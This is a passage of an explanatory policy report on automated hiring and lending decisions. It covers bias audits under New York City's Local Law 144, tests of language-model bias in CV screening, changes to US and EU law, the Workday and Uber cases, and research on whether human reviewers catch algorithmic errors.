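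The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios. It must also tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to grant the request.

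The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the result might help an applicant who sued under another law. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

The city's method can miss a large disparity when a tool gives scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants, whatever threshold the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

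### Why so few employers publish an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

This doesn't mean that the other 95% were breaking the law. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

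- it relies on the tool's output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

An employer that tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and it doesn't have to report this decision to the city or to applicants. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

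The city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting, according to SHRM. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM that the result was "absolutely toothless". The exemption for tools that merely inform a recruiter is hard to defend in practice. If 500 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 20 highest-ranked CVs, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, even if company policy is that a person makes every decision.

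Employers who are unsure whether they must publish also have little reason to do so. Publishing a low impact ratio could prompt a lawsuit, while not publishing carries no penalty unless the city investigates.

New York City hardly enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints but had received only two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made 12 calls to the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints, and nine never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

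The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. Because both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, neither could measure how many employers ignore the law altogether.

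The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which isn't reassuring because most complaints couldn't reach it. It agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, track the annual audits and, where useful, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to search for violators on its own initiative, to find out why so few people complain, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

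A new mayor and commissioner took over in January 2026 and promised tougher enforcement of consumer law. Their first orders dealt with hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the department doesn't appear to have announced one against an employer since the Comptroller's report. Better complaint handling will probably help only a little, because applicants who get no notice don't know they have a reason to complain.

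### Tests of language models that read CVs

Researchers don't need an employer's permission to test the language models that might screen its applicants. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan published an early test of three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job posting. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons, and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

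Later language models often lean the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of the large field experiment. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of invented candidates for each, with the same education, work history, age and sex but different names. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

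| Model | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names or men. Nine favoured Black names, although for two the gap could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the study included only one model from the older generation.

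The averages understate how often the models treated paired candidates differently. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a "yes" to only the White candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, gives the gap of 2.12 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, and most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some of them may be a reaction to any change of name rather than to race, but the rejected candidate would have a fair grievance either way.

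The four-fifths rule flags only impact ratios below 0.8, so it misses smaller gaps. If a model advances 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94.

The short prompts in this study may also understate the problem. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points only after adding realistic details to the prompts, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked with bare prompts but failed with the realistic ones. If a model selected 50% of one group and 38% of another, the ratio would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that tested the model with a bare prompt could miss a gap this large.

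Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that represent race and sex, and neutralized them as the model ran. This usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a closed model doesn't have.

A model may also discriminate in one task and not in another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them read 2,484 CVs and estimate a salary for each candidate. The study made 12 versions of every CV, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and ran each model both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as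 the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

Part of the gap came from how the researchers wrote the CVs. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

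Gao and colleagues counted interviews and mostly found an advantage for women, while Keita and colleagues looked at pay and found one for men. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but an employer that uses a model for both interview and pay decisions should test both. Both studies also used mainly small or older models, so neither can replace a test of the model, prompt and job posting that an employer uses.

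### The federal rule on lending

For decades, Regulation B recognized disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April that took effect on 21 July. The rule also restricts the credit programmes that for-profit lenders can offer to disadvantaged groups, and narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.

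The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reads those words as referring to the reason for a decision, not its effects. It adds that the Supreme Court has never held that every discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims. An April 2025 executive order, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, also argued on policy grounds that the doctrine pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits.

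Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the CFPB adopted its proposal unaltered. Opponents can point to the old Regulation B, which stated that Congress had intended an effects test and cited committee reports from the 1970s. They also have a practical argument, especially about learned models. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral input as a stand-in for race still breaks the law. But when a model learns a proxy by itself, nobody at the lender may have intended to discriminate, so a ban on intentional discrimination does little to prevent it.

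Two non-profit groups and two consultancies, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued on 27 May. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that the acting director's appointment was invalid. The consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, work on fair lending, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

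The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force. The two sides are scheduled to exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the statute lacks the phrases that the justices have relied on in other disparate-impact cases.

Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change the statute.

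### What the states still enforce

State law matters more now that the federal regulator has withdrawn. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognize disparate impact in lending, according to Leung (2026).

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. She said that one of its models had used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them. A settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but the case illustrates the kind of problem that testing a model's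 effects can find. A paired test that changed only the applicant's name would have missed it, because the college's default rate would have stayed the same.

Under an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, employers break the law if their use of AI discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally, in decisions such as recruitment, promotion or dismissal. The amendment also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. It requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions, but it doesn't require an audit.

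California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, don't require an audit either. They confirm that the state's existing ban on employment discrimination applies to such systems, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the test was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test well, whereas New York City's law mainly rewards them for having an audit to post. But the incentive works only if applicants can bring a case, and the lawsuit against Workday has shown that this can be difficult.

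### Can applicants sue the developer?

In 2023, Derek Mobley alleged in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. The federal court in California held that Workday isn't an employment agency, because it doesn't recruit people. But the court said Workday could still be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

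On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further on the California claims, holding that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. She also let applicants from other states rely on California law because Workday designs and runs the tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These rulings only allow the claims to proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

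More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

In its November request to stop the group claims, Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. According to Bot Mutiny, 112 of the employers the plaintiffs named had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday says applicants describe being rejected or hearing nothing in the same way from both groups of employers. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

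Comparing selection rates at those two sets of employers would be a much better test than applicants' recollections. But the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include age, so their expert didn't analyse it. Workday's customers hold the applicant records, and some of them had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday doesn't control the records and so can't be made to produce them.

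Workday has tested its software for bias and says so in a public fact sheet. A magistrate judge ruled that it may keep the test data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. But she ordered Workday to hand over the reports it had filed with the government about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

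The ruling on the test data gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. That may encourage some of them to look for problems they would otherwise prefer not to know about. It also lets a developer advertise that it tests for bias while applicants, and perhaps even the employers that buy the software, never see the impact ratios.

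## Does human review make automated decisions safer?

Human review makes automated decisions safer mainly when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked, and the time and authority to act on it. Laws in Europe and the United States increasingly require a person to take part, but they rarely require anyone to show that this person catches mistakes. In studies of judges, managers and caseworkers who use automated scores, some improve on the software, but many don't.

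### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples. An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

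A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. The SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) made this harder. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave her a poor score, and the German court hearing her case found that banks refused almost everyone with such a score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants might not get an explanation from either firm, since SCHUFA could say the decision was the bank's and the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

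The court also treated Article 22 as a ban, so an applicant is protected even if she never objects. But it didn't say how often a lender must depart from the score to show that its employees really decide. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employee's review must be more than a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

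### The €825 million fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for leaving decisions about drivers to software, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the accounts permanently. Blocked drivers couldn't earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

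The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, but it has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported that only one GDPR fine has been larger. Uber told reporters that the penalty was disproportionate. It said its current policies include human review and that it no longer uses software alone to block anyone permanently.

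In a case that drivers brought against Uber, the company argued that its employees had reviewed the fraud findings. An Amsterdam appeals court ruled in April 2023 that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

The fine may deter other companies, but it came at least four years after the events and doesn't compensate the drivers. Job applicants may get regulators' attention sooner, because the European Data Protection Board plans a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. In these yearly actions, national authorities all examine the same subject.

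### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that is separate from the omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. The Commission's version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organizations may make them under certain conditions. It would also let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could make the same decision.

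The digital rights network EDRi objects to both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The change to the contract test seems more important in practice. The list of exceptions would stay the same, but a lender could use the contract exception much more easily. At present, an applicant can argue that the lender doesn't need to automate refusals because a loan officer could read the applications, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

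Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, have resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, described a compromise that keeps the ban with limited exceptions. The draft of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject to" such decisions and keeps the right to human intervention. But its preamble adopts the Commission's looser contract test. The fact that a person could make the decision wouldn't stop a company from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

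So the May draft restores the structure of Article 22 but loses some of its substance. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had welcomed an earlier Council text for dropping the change to that structure, but the later drafts show that other changes mattered too.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of its press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The May draft indicates the governments' thinking on Article 22 but is not the agreed text. A draft report in the European Parliament largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Talks between the institutions can start only once Parliament has settled its own position, as White explained on 22 October in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until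 the institutions agree on a new law, the current Article 22 applies.

### What must the reviewer be able to do?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties for lending and hiring to 2 December 2027.

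Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene. It doesn't require a bank to have someone examine each refusal, or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could formally comply by having a trained employee, a manual and an override button, even if nobody ever used the button.

Colorado's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, has a more concrete definition, though the enforcement freeze in the xAI case covers it too. If a system materially influenced a decision that went against someone, she can ask for "meaningful human review". Davis Wright Tremaine list what the reviewer needs:

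- the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- training for the task;
- information about the system's intended use, its limitations, its types of input and the main factors behind the output.

The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not simply defer to the software. For a rejected job applicant, this should mean someone reads her CV and not just its score.

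However, a deployer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the earlier example, a recruiter opens only 20 of 500 CVs. If the other 480 applicants all asked for a ten-minute review, the reviews would take 80 hours. An employer might call that unreasonable, although probably few applicants would ask. And if the employer has already filled the job, the reviewer may have nothing to offer an applicant who should have been on the shortlist.

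California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or thinks it is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

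SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, takes these details from law firms' summaries and doubts that the reviewers will be independent enough. It compares the new law with Amazon's practice at a Baltimore warehouse, where the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon's lawyer had written that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The company replied that supervisors could override the system, but this doesn't show whether any of them did.

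The duty to corroborate goes further than an override button because the employer can't use the output unless the reviewer finds something to support it. But the corroboration is worth little if it comes from the same source as the output. A manager who has seen a worker's low productivity score may write a poor evaluation because of it, and the reviewer may then cite the evaluation as support. Workers also can't sue under the law, which the state enforces with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Employers don't have to tell workers about the system until after the decision.

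### How judges in Virginia and Kentucky used risk scores

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state aimed to send the lowest-risk quarter of those who would otherwise be jailed to alternatives such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), compared sentences before and after the change, and for people just above and just below the cutoff for recommending leniency.

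Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges departed from the tool's scores for young defendants, who get high scores because they reoffend more often. Judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they think young people are less to blame, and they remained so when using the tool. Whether a reviewer's override counts as an error depends on the purpose of the decision. These overrides were mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime, but if a sentence should also reflect blame, the judges were correcting for something the tool was never designed to measure.

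A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that racial disparities in bail decisions grew after the law took effect. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents adopted the lenient default more often. The same judge was also more likely to override the default for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one.

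The second finding weakens the case for human discretion as a protection against biased software. The disparity arose when judges decided for which defendants they would ignore the Kentucky tool's recommendation, so a test of the tool alone could not have detected it.

Albright later separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023). She compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point out that they followed the official advice if a defendant commits a violent crime after release.

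The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the opposite risk, in which the person takes the blame for the machine. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Both risks seem possible. A judge who follows a tool's recommendation can share the blame with it, while a warehouse supervisor who approves a dismissal may be the only person whose name is on it. In either case, the reviewer has little reason to look for the software's mistakes.

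### Do overrides improve on the software?

A reviewer who often overrides software can make its decisions worse. The invented lender refuses 200 people, of whom 140 would have repaid. Suppose a reviewer overturns 50 of these refusals at random. About 35 of those people will repay and 15 will default. The lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses nine on each default, so her overrides cost it 100 units, although 35 good payers get loans they deserved. The lender comes out ahead only if more than 45 of the 50 repay, so she needs information about these applicants that the scorecard doesn't include.

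Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this for bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They again faced the selective labels problem, but the court assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges helped the researchers estimate what would have happened to those detained by stricter judges if they had been released.

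One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less strongly to dramatic facts about a case.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that had introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose lower-scoring candidates over higher-scoring ones hired people who left sooner. Some exceptions may have been justified, but on average the managers' judgement didn't make up for ignoring the scores. However, how long people stay is only one measure of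 a good hire.

These results suggest that courts and employers should limit overrides to people who have shown that they make them well, rather than ban overrides entirely. This requires records of who overrode which decisions and what happened afterward.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The most direct test of a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that adds up points for nine facts, in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that providing the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did next. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

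A trial like this can also show whether the score made decisions more accurate, even though some outcomes stay hidden. Suppose 2,000 defendants are split at random into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score only for the first group. About the same number in each group, *N*, would behave well if released. If 620 people in the first group and 600 in the second are released without cash bail and behave well, the judge has wrongly imposed cash bail on *N* − 620 people with the score and *N* − 600 without it. That is about 20 fewer people with the score, whatever the value of *N*.

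Members of the same team used this reasoning in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) and found that the PSA's recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail. They also estimated that the PSA alone would generally have done worse than the judges, whether or not the judges had seen its advice.

This result may not contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it, because the two studies involved different courts, tools and comparisons. Angelova and colleagues looked at the cases where judge and algorithm disagreed, while the Wisconsin team compared whole sets of decisions. The PSA also leaves out most of what a judge can see. A court therefore can't assume from a study done elsewhere that its judges are better or worse than its tool.

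### Recruiters and biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased recommendation about CVs. The researchers asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. They matched the CVs for quality and used names and memberships to suggest that candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants got recommendations from a simulated AI set to favour one group to varying degrees.

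Participants who had no AI, or an AI without racial bias, chose candidates from each racial group at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

The participants weren't hiring for their own company, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care. But a recruiter with 500 applications has less time for each CV. The bias in the recommendations was simulated, so a newer language model wouldn't change the finding about people, though it might give recruiters fewer biased recommendations to follow.

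Having participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status helped a little. They became 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but the AI still influenced their choices a good deal.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for laws on human oversight, because institutions usually buy software for tasks where they expect it to outperform their staff.

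### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". The policies depend on people judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting it, which Green argues people can't do reliably. He concludes that the policies do harm by making it look acceptable to use algorithms that are too flawed to use alone.

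Part of Green's evidence comes from his own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), lay people predicted defendants' behaviour with help from a risk tool. Their predictions were less accurate than the tool's alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the tool's. They were also more likely to raise their risk estimates on the tool's advice when the defendant was Black.

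Several of the rules described earlier fit the second step of his argument. New York City exempts a hiring tool from its bias audit if recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the secret COMPAS formula if they gave independent reasons for their sentences. Article 22 no longer applies once a person really makes the decision. In each case, involving a person removes or weakens some other check on the software, whether or not that person catches errors. Ben Wagner (2019) calls the extreme version "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp the output.

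Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency, not to remove people from decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The case for putting the burden on the agency is that it is proposing the change and can run a trial more easily than an outsider can. Still, the standard is demanding, and an agency could object that nobody requires such proof of its existing procedures, which also rely on fallible officials.

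### Where people do catch errors

The best reply to Green comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which didn't fit the score.

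*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on the same office over four years. The rates of investigation for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points, but would have differed by 20 if the staff had simply followed the algorithm. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff made better decisions, because nobody can be sure which families needed an investigation. But it is the reverse of what happened in Kentucky, so human discretion can either narrow or widen racial disparities.

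Staff in Allegheny County had their own information about each family, and considering cases was their main job. Participants in the CV experiment had no information beyond the CVs and no stake in the result. These differences may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, although no experiment has varied them one at a time in a real agency.

Appeals also give the reviewer new information, which the person affected supplies. The results of the US credit report study described earlier are encouraging, since bureaus changed a report for 21% of the people who checked theirs with expert help. In US health insurance, private Medicare insurers refused 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in 2022, according to the research organization KFF, though not all of these refusals involved software. Patients and doctors appealed about 10% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly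 reversed 83% of those.

People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the insurers would probably have reversed fewer than 83% of the refusals that nobody appealed. Even so, it seems unlikely that all of those refusals were correct. Appeals correct errors only for people who know they can appeal and have the time, so they can't replace a check on uncontested refusals.

### Which designs have evidence behind them?

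Having reviewers form their own view before they see the score is one of the best-supported ways to improve human review. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the disadvantage of the clear formula disappeared when people first made their own estimates. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make a choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an employer that lets its recruiters choose their own software may not get the safest version.

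Adding an explanation to the recommendation is a weaker safeguard. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. A loan officer who reads "card use: −80" beside a refusal may find the refusal more convincing without checking it.

Warnings and general training don't seem to help much either. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research, much of it on pilots and control-room operators, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, and that instructions don't prevent it. The part of Article 14 that expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias may therefore do little to reduce it. Training may work better if it includes examples of the automation failing. In an experiment by Bahner,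 Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen an automated aid go wrong during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

The same review supports giving reviewers enough time, since people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention. The case for independent evidence rests mainly on Allegheny County and on the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Colorado and California ask for such evidence in some form. Reviewers can't correct a decision without the authority to change it, but no trial seems to have measured how much that authority adds.

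An institution can test its reviewers by planting errors in the cases they check and counting how many they catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. A bank could add invented applications with a wrong income or a misread payment record. It would have to make sure the invented files didn't affect real customers, and the test would cover only the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

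Overrides also let the lender learn whether applicants repay after a reviewer overturns their refusals. If 48 of the 50 people in the earlier example repay, the reviewer has earned the lender 30 units and found a group that the scorecard treats too harshly. If only 35 repay, she is doing no better than chance. When a reviewer upholds 1,000 refusals in a row, the lender gets no such evidence and can't tell whether the scorecard was right each time or she had stopped reading the files.

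## What must be checked before a system may be used?

In December 2026, few lenders or employers have to show that an automated system works before they use it on people. The EU wrote the most detailed list of checks but has postponed it to December 2027. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect, and US bank regulators replaced their guidance on testing models with new guidance they won't enforce. California requires some businesses to assess the risks first, and the Canadian and US governments require their own agencies to do the same. In most of these schemes, the organization that wants to use or sell the system does the checks itself.

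### A CV tool and a credit model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks CVs, and a bank builds its own model to score loan applicants. The AI Act lists both uses as high-risk. The firm is a developer (a "provider" in the Act) and its customers are deployers, while the bank is both. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and both of these do.

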